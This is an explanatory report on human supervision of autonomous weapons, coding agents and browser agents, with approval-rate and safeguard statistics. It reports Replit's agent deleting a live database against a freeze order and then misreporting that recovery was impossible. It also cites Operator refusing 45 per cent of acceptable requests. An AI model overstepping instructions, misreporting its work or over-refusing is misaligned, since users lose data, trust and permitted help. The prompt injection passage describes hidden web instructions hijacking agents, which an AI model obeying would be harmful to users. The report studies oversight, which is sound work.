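| How did anyone test this? | Plans for testing exist | Controls, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment |

The second review is demanding because the reviewers need evidence that people can use the weapon with judgment, which is more than Patriot's developers had to show. However, nobody has to measure whether an operator can react in time. A weapon that actually passed the review would come close to the "specified before launch" outcome.

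The directive also defines fielding broadly, as any operational use, even of a prototype from a technology demonstration. Predator was such a prototype when it went to Bosnia. The directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft, but the Pentagon could not field an armed autonomous drone in this way today without a review or a waiver.

The first review comes before formal development, which starts much later than the term suggests. For major programmes, it starts at Milestone B, when the Pentagon commits to developing a particular system, and for others after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already settled the basic design. Horowitz stresses that the directive does not limit research, prototyping or experiments "in any way".

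The text is slightly broader than his summary. It applies to design and testing, and makes the armed services responsible from the start for designing weapons that allow human judgment. But no senior official has to check whether they have done so until the early experiments are over. A service can therefore demonstrate a prototype in public with all five questions unanswered and still follow the required procedure.

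### Exemptions and an unpublished count

Many weapons do not need a senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because they attack only targets that an operator has selected. Weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people.

Horowitz argues that the military's ordinary procedures are enough for these defensive weapons, and cites the Phalanx gun, which the Navy has used since 1980 and recently fired at Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for the same exemption, but Patriot's record under the Army's ordinary procedures is a reason to doubt his argument.

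Targeting software also largely escapes senior review, because a system like Maven is semi-autonomous at most as long as people choose the targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select targets and direct weapons at them without further human intervention. It argues that the decision to strike is moving from the drone to the software that commands it, so a rule about drones will not cover that decision.

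The deputy secretary of defence can also waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need". Congress has since required notification of such waivers, under the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

The number of weapons that have passed or failed senior review is not public. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had needed one, according to Breaking Defense. When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it was still unclear whether any weapon had needed one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss the process for any particular weapon.

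An absence of reviews in the directive's first seven years could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or that programmes had kept a person in charge of target selection to avoid the process. Horowitz found that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed autonomous weapons were forbidden, which gives some support to the second explanation. Either way, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how strict the reviewers are.

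### From AlphaDogfight to drone wingmen

In August 2020, DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between AI pilots in simulated F-16 fighters. The winner, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced human F-16 pilot in all five dogfights. The simulator gave the software its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. The contest tested flying and shooting, and no one was assigned to supervise the winner.

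DARPA and the Air Force then put AI pilots in a real aircraft, the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022 and flew it in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. Safety pilots aboard could take over at any time but did not need to during the dogfights.

The safety pilots were well suited to supervising the test because they had a view from the cockpit, familiar controls and no other aircraft to fly. But they were supervising an experiment, and an aircraft without a cockpit has no place for a safety pilot.

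The Air Force's planned collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters. The first two prototypes, from General Atomics and Anduril, flew in 2025. Horowitz describes the aircraft as flying largely by themselves while a pilot in one of the fighters oversees the use of force.

This settles who decides to shoot, but supervising the drone is much harder than the safety pilots' job was. The supervisor also has to fly a fighter, sees the drone's situation mainly through a data link, and is likely to be busiest when the drone most needs attention. In 2023 the Air Force was planning for about 1,000 of the drones, two for each of 500 fighters. That ratio was a planning assumption, not a measured limit on how many drones one pilot can supervise in combat.

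Under the directive, a drone wingman that attacks only targets its human pilot has selected is semi-autonomous, so it needs no senior review. Horowitz also imagines a second generation, which a commander would send to destroy enemy bombers and which would fire at each one it identified. That change would require both reviews, because the directive treats an existing weapon that gains autonomy as a new case.

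By then the Air Force might already own the first generation of jets, along with the data links, cockpit displays and training built around them. Reviewers could still reject the new software, but they would find it much harder to insist on a different display or a second crew member in the fighter. These aircraft are not yet in operational service, so the lag has not begun and there is still time to test whether a busy pilot can supervise two of them.

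### Replicator and its successors

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defence who signed the revised directive in January 2023, announced Replicator that August. She wanted the military to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, such as small drones and boats, within 18 to 24 months. This public goal specified a quantity and a deadline but not who would supervise the machines. Three months later, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the initiative might hasten decisions about how far to let the machines act alone. In that case, the buying schedule would determine how quickly the policy was made.

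The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group replaced Replicator in late 2025, with a budget of $225 million. According to CSIS, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, about 240 times as much.

In the summer of 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the department's leaders. The headline of *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), which covers the order, refers to "new oversight", but this means control of programmes, not supervision of a weapon in use. On 30 September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

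A one-page memo of 30 November set the first deadlines. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists these:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics.
- By 31 December, discuss the command's proposed powers with Congress.
- By 7 January 2027, nominate a commander.
- By 1 October 2027, reach initial operational capability.

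New careers in robotics could affect who supervises the machines and how well those supervisors are trained. None of the published deadlines covers what the supervisors will see, how long they will have to react or how anyone will test them. The command's approved mission also focuses mostly on building unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. A one-page memo can't be expected to include a display standard, but it does show what the command's leaders have promised to deliver first.

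NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that, for an October 2026 review, the Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

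That last answer is the most relevant to oversight. The directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding any autonomous weapon that needs senior review, so "don't know" would not be good enough by then. But some of the projects surveyed were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. The survey also covered only ten projects, while the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, and it asked about responsible AI in general. It therefore can't show how many projects have worked out what their supervisors will do.

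The Pentagon office that helps teach these principles was allowed to hire ten people starting in 2023, but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. The Pentagon agreed with the agency's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not done so as of 22 October.

Replicator has ended, but it does not fit the "lapsed" outcome. Its successors are buying the same kinds of weapon on a far larger scale, and the question of who will supervise those weapons remains unresolved.

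### The case for deciding later

Horowitz's examples are the best argument against fixing the form of supervision early. The missile targets ships or aircraft, which software can identify fairly reliably, so a human decision at launch may be enough. An autonomous tank would meet a much wider variety of situations and targets. He expects a tank to need a lot of human oversight and a narrower set of missions. A single standard written in advance would probably be too strict for the missile or too loose for the tank.

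Some forms of supervision may also be impossible in the conditions where people most want the weapon. A typical strike by a single small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people. Most drones now depend on a continuous link to an operator, according to CSIS, and jamming can make them drift off course or crash. If the Pentagon required an operator to approve every shot over a live link, the weapon might be well supervised but stop working when an enemy jams the radio.

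Tests can show which kinds of supervision are useful. The X-62A flights let pilots learn what it is like to sit in an aircraft while software flies it in a dogfight, which nobody could have learned from a requirements document. CSIS wants the military to begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises now, so that doctrine and tactics develop alongside the technology.

CSIS adds that delay is dangerous because Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. This part of its argument is weaker, since CSIS also says in the same paper that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, though Russia has come closest. But the general point about delay doesn't depend on Russia being ahead, because a military that waits for a complete theory of supervision may have to improvise one in wartime, as the Patriot units did with their launchers on standby.

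The objection to postponing oversight is that early design choices become too hard to change, which is Collingridge's dilemma applied to weapons. The strength of this objection depends on the part of the design. Software that decides which targets a drone may attack is relatively easy to change, and the directive requires developers to show that they can reprogram a weapon quickly. The number of seats in a fighter, the capacity of a data link and the number of drones per pilot are much harder to change, because they determine what the military buys and how many people it trains.

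CSIS praises Ukraine for building its battlefield software around modern drones first and connecting older equipment afterwards, because retrofitting an old system is much harder. If that is true, it is probably also true of the displays and controls people use to supervise drones.

The case for deciding later therefore justifies not fixing one standard for every weapon, but it is a poor reason to leave the intended supervisor out of the experiments. The Air Force could ask a pilot to fly a fighter while overseeing two drones, cut the link to one without warning, and have the other pick out a friendly aircraft. This test wouldn't commit the Air Force to a final design, and it would reveal an unworkable arrangement while changing it was still cheap. The directive already makes the services responsible for "experimentation strategies", so they would not need a new rule to run such tests.

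### A rewrite in 90 days

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the autonomy directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December.

The memorandum could lead to a stricter rule or a looser one. It calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, and it holds commanders accountable. It also directs agencies to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision. He asked how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment.

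Others want the update to settle what the terms mean. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons. This confusion matters because the labels help determine whether a weapon needs senior review.

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a more specific rule in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the review process into law and spell out what human judgment requires:

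- Human operators can supervise the weapon and intervene or end its operation.
- A fail-safe allows manual control.
- The people in control receive adequate monitoring data.
- The system keeps records of how it selected targets.

The draft would also create a store of data on failures and near misses, which could have helped Patriot's evaluators. The list covers most of an oversight design, but it doesn't mention how long a supervisor needs to react. The committee gave the Pentagon's operational test office the job of checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The committee also largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

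The bill was still before Congress in late October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* called for strong safeguards in the final version.

### Anthropic's contract limits

Anthropic refused to let the military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the government blacklisted it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. Anthropic's limit was stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which permits autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limit did not obviously conflict with Maven's use of Claude, because people approve Maven's strikes.

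The June memorandum made the government's side of the argument general policy. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

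The government has a strong argument about control in wartime. If a supplier could switch off a model during an operation, people outside the chain of command could put soldiers at risk. The statement that NOTUS quotes likewise places responsibility for lawful use with the operator and the chain of command rather than "within the software itself". CSIS similarly thinks the military should own the software that coordinates drones, so that a chief executive's decision cannot interrupt it.

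Anthropic's refusal is easier to understand given how little outsiders can learn about the Pentagon's reviews. A supplier cannot look up whether a weapon containing its model passed a senior review or received an exemption or a waiver. A limit in the contract is a crude substitute for that information, but it does not depend on trusting a process the supplier cannot see.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagree about who may set limits, but their dispute does not address most of the oversight design. A contractual ban restricts what a model may do, and making commanders responsible establishes who answers for mistakes, but neither determines how people would supervise a weapon in use. If Anthropic's model stays out of autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can look for another supplier, and the question of how to supervise the weapons will remain.

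In June 2026, The Next Web described the dispute as ongoing. By then the memorandum had made a compromise harder, because it committed the whole national security establishment to the Pentagon's position on vendor control.

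## Coding agents and the approval of each action

A coding agent is an AI model with tools to read and edit a project's files and run commands on a computer. The user describes the result they want, and the agent may take hundreds of steps to produce it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked the user to approve almost every step that could change something. Since August 2026, the default on most paid plans has been for another AI model to check the riskier steps instead.

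A coding agent's mistakes seldom endanger anyone's life, and many are easy to undo because programmers keep earlier versions of their code. But an agent can delete a database or publish a private file, and restoring an earlier version of the code won't undo either. Coding agents are much easier to study than weapons or cars because the developer can record every approval, and researchers can show a user a dangerous request without putting anyone at risk.

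### Where a person can step in

| Method | When the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each command | Before every action | The user faces a long series of mostly harmless requests |
| Approve a plan | Before the work starts | The plan may leave out the step that causes harm |
| Review the finished change | After the work | It is too late if the agent has already deleted data or sent something out |
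| Limit what the agent can reach | During setup | Limits take work to maintain and can block useful tasks |

Approving each command is in-the-loop control. Users can also let the agent run while they watch and interrupt it if needed, which is on-the-loop control. Limiting the agent's reach is the only method in the table that keeps working when nobody is paying attention. A sandbox does this by running the agent in an isolated environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

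### Devin's launch

Cognition, an American start-up, announced Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Its videos showed Devin planning tasks, writing and running code, and fixing its own errors. Cognition reported that Devin resolved 13.86 per cent of a sample of real software problems without help, far more than earlier systems.

Cognition said much less about supervision in the announcement. Devin worked in a sandbox, reported its progress in real time and accepted feedback, so the company had at least considered what users would see and what the agent could reach. But it did not specify which actions would need a person's approval, or report any test of whether users would catch mistakes. Devin had failed on about six out of seven problems, so it mattered a great deal whether users could recognize a bad result.

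### Replit's deleted database

Replit lets people with no programming experience build and publish apps by chatting with an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using it to build an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

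Lemkin ordered the freeze only in conversation. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but Replit's software enforced none of them, and the agent had direct access to the live data. SaaStr admits it had never realized that the app used one database for both testing and real customers. Lemkin was clearly in charge, but he did not know how far the agent's access went, and he could not block changes while still discussing the project with it.

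One existing safeguard let users restore an earlier version of a project. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, this also reversed database changes. The agent told Lemkin that a restore would not work in his case, but he tried it anyway and recovered the data. He told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he later learned.

The agent had caused the failure and was also Lemkin's main source of information about it. Press reports emphasised its apology, in which it attributed the deletion to panic. A language model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, and Lemkin had just seen this agent give a wrong answer about recovery.

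Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". Tessl reported that the company began separating test databases from live ones the following Monday. Replit moved quickly partly because it had already started working on the change. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the developer of an online basketball game complained of "walking on eggshells" with every update. Another user replied that Replit was testing separate databases and linked to a post from about 2 July, more than two weeks before the deletion became public.

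Replit announced in its *August 1, 2025* (2025) release notes that its agent could now consult the company's documentation. It added a plan mode five weeks later (Replit, 2025).

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| About 2 July 2025 | Replit is already testing separate databases |
| 18 July | Lemkin reports the deletion on X |
| 21 July | Separate databases start to reach users |
| 1 August | The agent gains access to Replit's documentation |
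| 5 September | Replit releases plan mode |
| 8 June 2026 | Replit shuts down the old databases that copied apps still shared |

The last step shows that the separation took longer than the first announcement suggested. Under the old system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used the same database.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify a live database and can only read a copy of it. If the agent has changed the structure of the test database, those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Before applying them, Replit flags anything that could remove data, lets the user try the new version on a copy, and waits for approval. This check is much better placed than one in the middle of a chat, because the user makes a single decision just before live data is at risk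 and is told what could be lost. The documentation doesn't cover whether users without programming experience understand the warning.

Plan mode is harder to assess because Replit's pages describe it differently. On one page, Replit describes a switch that lets users discuss a project "without modifying your project's code or data". On another, it presents planning as needing no separate mode and advises users to say so if they want a plan without implementation. If the second page describes the current product, a user who wants the agent to hold off again has to rely on an instruction in the chat, which did not work for Lemkin.

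SaaStr praised the changes but objected that users still could not enforce a true freeze. Replit tells users that they own the code the agent generates and are responsible for it, much as Tesla tells drivers that they are responsible for the car. Replit fits the "partly caught up" outcome. The separate databases address the cause of Lemkin's loss without relying on the agent to obey or the user to watch.

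### Claude Code's original default

When Anthropic released Claude Code in early 2025, its approach to supervision was clearer than Cognition's or Replit's. By default, the agent asked before every file change and every command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". Users saw the exact command and could take as long as they liked before approving or refusing it. Anthropic had not published any test of whether users would refuse the right actions.

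Later figures suggest that many users were not really reviewing the requests. Anthropic's engineering post from about March 2026 reports that users accepted 93 per cent of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. Neither figure comes with a sample size or time period, so the difference may not mean much.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 per cent, and Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably routine. But many users also chose to avoid approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

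### An experiment on approval

Anthropic tested the reviewers more directly through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

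Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

An approval step can therefore exist and provide very little oversight. The records of this experiment would show a human decision on every command, yet 910 of the 1,053 people approved the dangerous one. Hawley's complaint about the "warm body" at an air-defence console applies here, but a coding agent's user also gets requests in the middle of other work, dozens or hundreds of times a day, and each refusal delays a task the user wants finished. Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which gives users plenty of time to get into the habit of approving requests.

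The 13.6 per cent figure probably doesn't carry over directly to professional work. The testers were using a practice environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone working on their employer's systems. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. These differences are less likely to explain the decline within a session, because the testers being compared worked under the same conditions.

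### What users do with experience

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (McCain et al., Anthropic, 2026) reports how often Claude Code users let the agent run a whole session without any manual approval. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions.

McCain and colleagues drew a smoothed curve through data on interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025. They published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The curve shows that experienced users approve less by hand, but not how much of the difference comes from experience itself.

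The same users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it stops. McCain and colleagues interpret this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but an interruption does not necessarily prevent harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but stopping a dangerous action was not among the common reasons listed.

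Watching also gets harder as agents work for longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. Bainbridge thought a person could keep watching a screen where little happens for no more than half an hour.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 80 per cent came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73 per cent seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls and sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the figures for human involvement are upper limits. Human involvement was lower on the hardest tasks, at 67 per cent of calls, than on the simplest, at 87 per cent.

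### Automatic approval

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial in March 2026. It works in this order:

1. The agent can read and search files, and edit files inside the project, without anyone's approval. Reading changes nothing, and a programmer can review and reverse the edits later.
2. For anything riskier, a classifier, which is a separate AI model, checks the action against what the user has asked for.
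3. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent found matching branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier is designed to block such a deletion because a request this vague doesn't authorize an irreversible action that affects other people.

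On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, except for users who had already chosen a different setting. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. Large organizations were to get notice before the change reached them.

### The case for fewer checks

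Anthropic argues that constant approval requests from agents waste a person's limited attention, not that people should stop supervising them. McCain and colleagues write that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters". They advise regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, because they think this would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer.

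Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, so they are clearly reading the plans. However, the higher rate doesn't establish that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan, because people reject plans for many reasons, including taste.

In the experiment, which provides stronger evidence, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline during long sessions. Testers had approved 800 of the commands it blocked, and they stopped only six that it allowed. Adding a typical tester's review to auto mode would therefore have brought the total caught to 943, an improvement of about half a percentage point. Users who click through requests as these testers did would lose little safety by switching to auto mode.

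Careful reviewers have more to lose from switching to auto mode. In its engineering post, Anthropic reported a harder test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee had authorized. The classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine. In those cases, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Some of the 52 were included because an employee had refused them at the time, which shows that attentive people do catch such actions. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who really checks each action. Later versions have probably improved, but Anthropic does not appear to have published a new result for these cases.

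Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. It also leaves out unflagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, flagged sessions with serious harm would be a larger share of all auto mode sessions than of all manual ones.

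Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when customers leave agents running for hours. It reports that teams using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes, although early adopters may have been more productive anyway. But Anthropic also published the 17 per cent miss rate and the limits of its methods. It has released far more about how well its human supervisors perform than Tesla, Waymo or the Pentagon has about theirs.

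Claude Code fits the "replaced by another arrangement" outcome for routine work. Anthropic specified the approval step at launch, but it took about 18 months to publish a controlled test of human approvers, and by then it was ready to replace them. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. This may be right, since an expert protecting a system they know could do much better than a paid tester, but Anthropic has not published a measurement of the difference.

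## OpenAI's browser agents

A browser agent is an AI model that uses websites on a person's behalf, clicking and typing as the person would. OpenAI released its first, Operator, to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States on 23 January 2025. The user described a task, such as ordering groceries, and Operator carried it out in a remote browser that the user could watch. On launch day, OpenAI described Operator's supervision in detail and published test results for much of it, whereas Cognition had said little about supervision when it announced Devin ten months earlier.

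### Operator's safeguards

According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), the agent asked for approval before finishing any significant action, such as placing an order or sending an email. Its instructions, quoted in Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025), required it to ask before the final step of any task "with external side effects", but not before intermediate steps such as adding an item to a cart. Operator therefore asked for approval far less often than Claude Code did under its original default.

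Operator also handed control to the user for passwords, payment details and CAPTCHAs. It took no screenshots while the user typed, so the model never received the password. Users could take over at any time.

On sensitive sites such as email, Operator used "watch mode", which paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some tasks, including bank transfers, share trading and decisions on job applications.

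OpenAI also added defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or email. An agent that reads "forward this inbox to the following address" may obey. OpenAI trained the model to ignore such text and had a second model monitor the screen and pause the task if it detected an attack.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports these results:

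| Safeguard | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | How often the model asked when it should have, on 607 tasks | 92% |
| Handing over control | None reported | |
| Watch mode | None reported | |
| Refusing high-risk tasks, such as bank transfers | How often the model refused, on artificial examples | 94% |
| Refusing harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods | How often the model refused, on an internal test set | 97% |
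| Training against prompt injection | How often the model was susceptible, in 31 scenarios | 23%, down from 62% with no safeguards |
| Prompt injection monitor | Share of 77 attacks detected | 99% |

OpenAI tested a version of Operator without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors, eight of them easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimated that asking users to confirm actions cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90 per cent.

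That estimate looks optimistic. OpenAI measured how often the model asked for confirmation, but not whether users noticed mistakes when it did. If the model asks 92 per cent of the time, the risk can fall by 90 per cent only if users catch nearly every mistake they are shown. Most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment on coding agents approved a dangerous command. Operator's users may do better, because an email is easier to judge than a command and fewer requests should mean less approval fatigue. But someone could easily approve a medication reminder without checking the date.

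Watch mode has a similar weakness to Tesla's steering-wheel sensor, since a user can be active on the page without following what the agent is doing. But even a crude check on the user's presence is more useful in a browser than in a car, because a browser agent can usually stop halfway through a task without hurting anyone, while a car at 70 mph cannot simply pause when its driver looks away.

The refusals made Operator less useful. On OpenAI's standard test, it refused 45 per cent of acceptable requests, compared with 10 per cent for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. OpenAI had deliberately made the first release cautious.

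After testers found new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's detection rate from 79 to 99 per cent in a day. The increase shows how quickly the company could respond to attacks it knew about, but not how well the monitor would detect new ones. False alarms were rare, at 46 in 13,704 ordinary screens.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's *o3 CUA system card* lists confirmations, watch mode and refusals for a later version of Operator, built on o3. In July 2025, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent, which was available to many more subscribers and could also run code and read connected accounts such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) acknowledges that the wider availability and extra tools increased the overall risk.

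ChatGPT agent kept all of Operator's main safeguards, but they did not all improve. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares it with both versions of Operator:

| Test of the model | Original Operator | Operator on o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for confirmation when it should | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
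| Resists attacks that tell it to fetch private data and send it out | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The confirmation figure combines serious actions with less serious ones. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation before 100 per cent of financial transactions and 99.9 per cent of high-stakes messages. The results in the last two rows don't account for the monitors and confirmations that might have stopped an attack the model fell for. Even so, ChatGPT agent had access to more private data than the o3 version of Operator and was worse at resisting one way of stealing it.

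OpenAI was already considering requiring less oversight from users. It wrote in the system card that it "may revisit" watch mode, and in the launch post that it expected to keep adjusting how much oversight users had to provide. Users could also schedule a task to repeat every day, week or month, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*. People are unlikely to watch a task that they scheduled so they wouldn't have to think about it.

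Employers could see even less than users, because the logs OpenAI provided to large organizations included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions.

*ChatGPT Agent*, an outside assessment by the AI Agent Index, notes that the agent could sometimes continue if it asked for feedback and got none. On Sheridan's scale, this is closer to letting the user veto an action than to requiring the user's approval. The assessment separately lists checking out a shopping cart as an action that needed the user's input.

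### Atlas

In October 2025, OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with the agent built in. The agent could now act on sites where the user was already signed in. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) quotes an on-screen warning to users that "there is always some risk" of attackers defeating the safeguards and taking actions in the user's name.

OpenAI responded partly by limiting what the agent could do. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other apps on the computer. A user could also run it signed out of every site, so a successful attack would expose less. On certain sensitive sites, such as banks, the agent still paused to make sure the user was watching.

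Atlas did not last long. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gives 9 August 2026 as the date the browser would stop working. OpenAI has also withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs its users to ChatGPT Work.

### The cloud browser

ChatGPT Work can use websites in several ways. In the desktop app, the user and ChatGPT can look at the same page (OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*). ChatGPT can also use other desktop apps and the user's own Chrome browser, including sites where the user is signed in (OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*). The cloud browser, which runs remotely, is the closest successor to Operator.

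OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a cautious launch in the summer of 2026. The cloud browser worked only on public pages and could not sign in or pay for anything, so it could not reach the accounts where Operator had needed watch mode. It still asked the user to confirm actions that would be hard to undo, but tasks could continue after the user left the conversation.

OpenAI then added sign-in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a form that sends the password directly to the remote browser without showing it to the model. A second model checks the request for signs of phishing. After the user signs in, the agent can keep working with the app closed and the computer off.

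The largest change since Operator is that OpenAI seems to have dropped watch mode from its cloud browser, since the help page doesn't mention it. Watch mode paused Operator on an email site as soon as the user left the page. Users still have to approve consequential actions, but they no longer have to be present while the agent uses a private account.

Users can also reduce how often they are asked for approval. By default, the cloud browser asks before it visits a new website, but users can let ChatGPT approve sites that seem safe or, against OpenAI's advice, allow every site. Some users can also have ChatGPT approve low-risk actions in connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*.

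Taking over from the agent did not always work. The MacStories reviewer could not get the sign-in feature to work on a Mac. Sometimes the agent asked the reviewer to take over, but the screen froze or no login panel appeared. The feature worked better on an iPhone. These failures only left tasks unfinished, but a user trying to stop a mistake would need the controls to respond.

### The first and latest versions compared

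| Question | Operator, January 2025 | Cloud browser, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who supervises? | The user, who could run several tasks at once | The user, with a second model checking sign-in requests |
| What do they see? | The agent's browser, and a request before the final step | Requests for approval, then the result with its source and sometimes screenshots |
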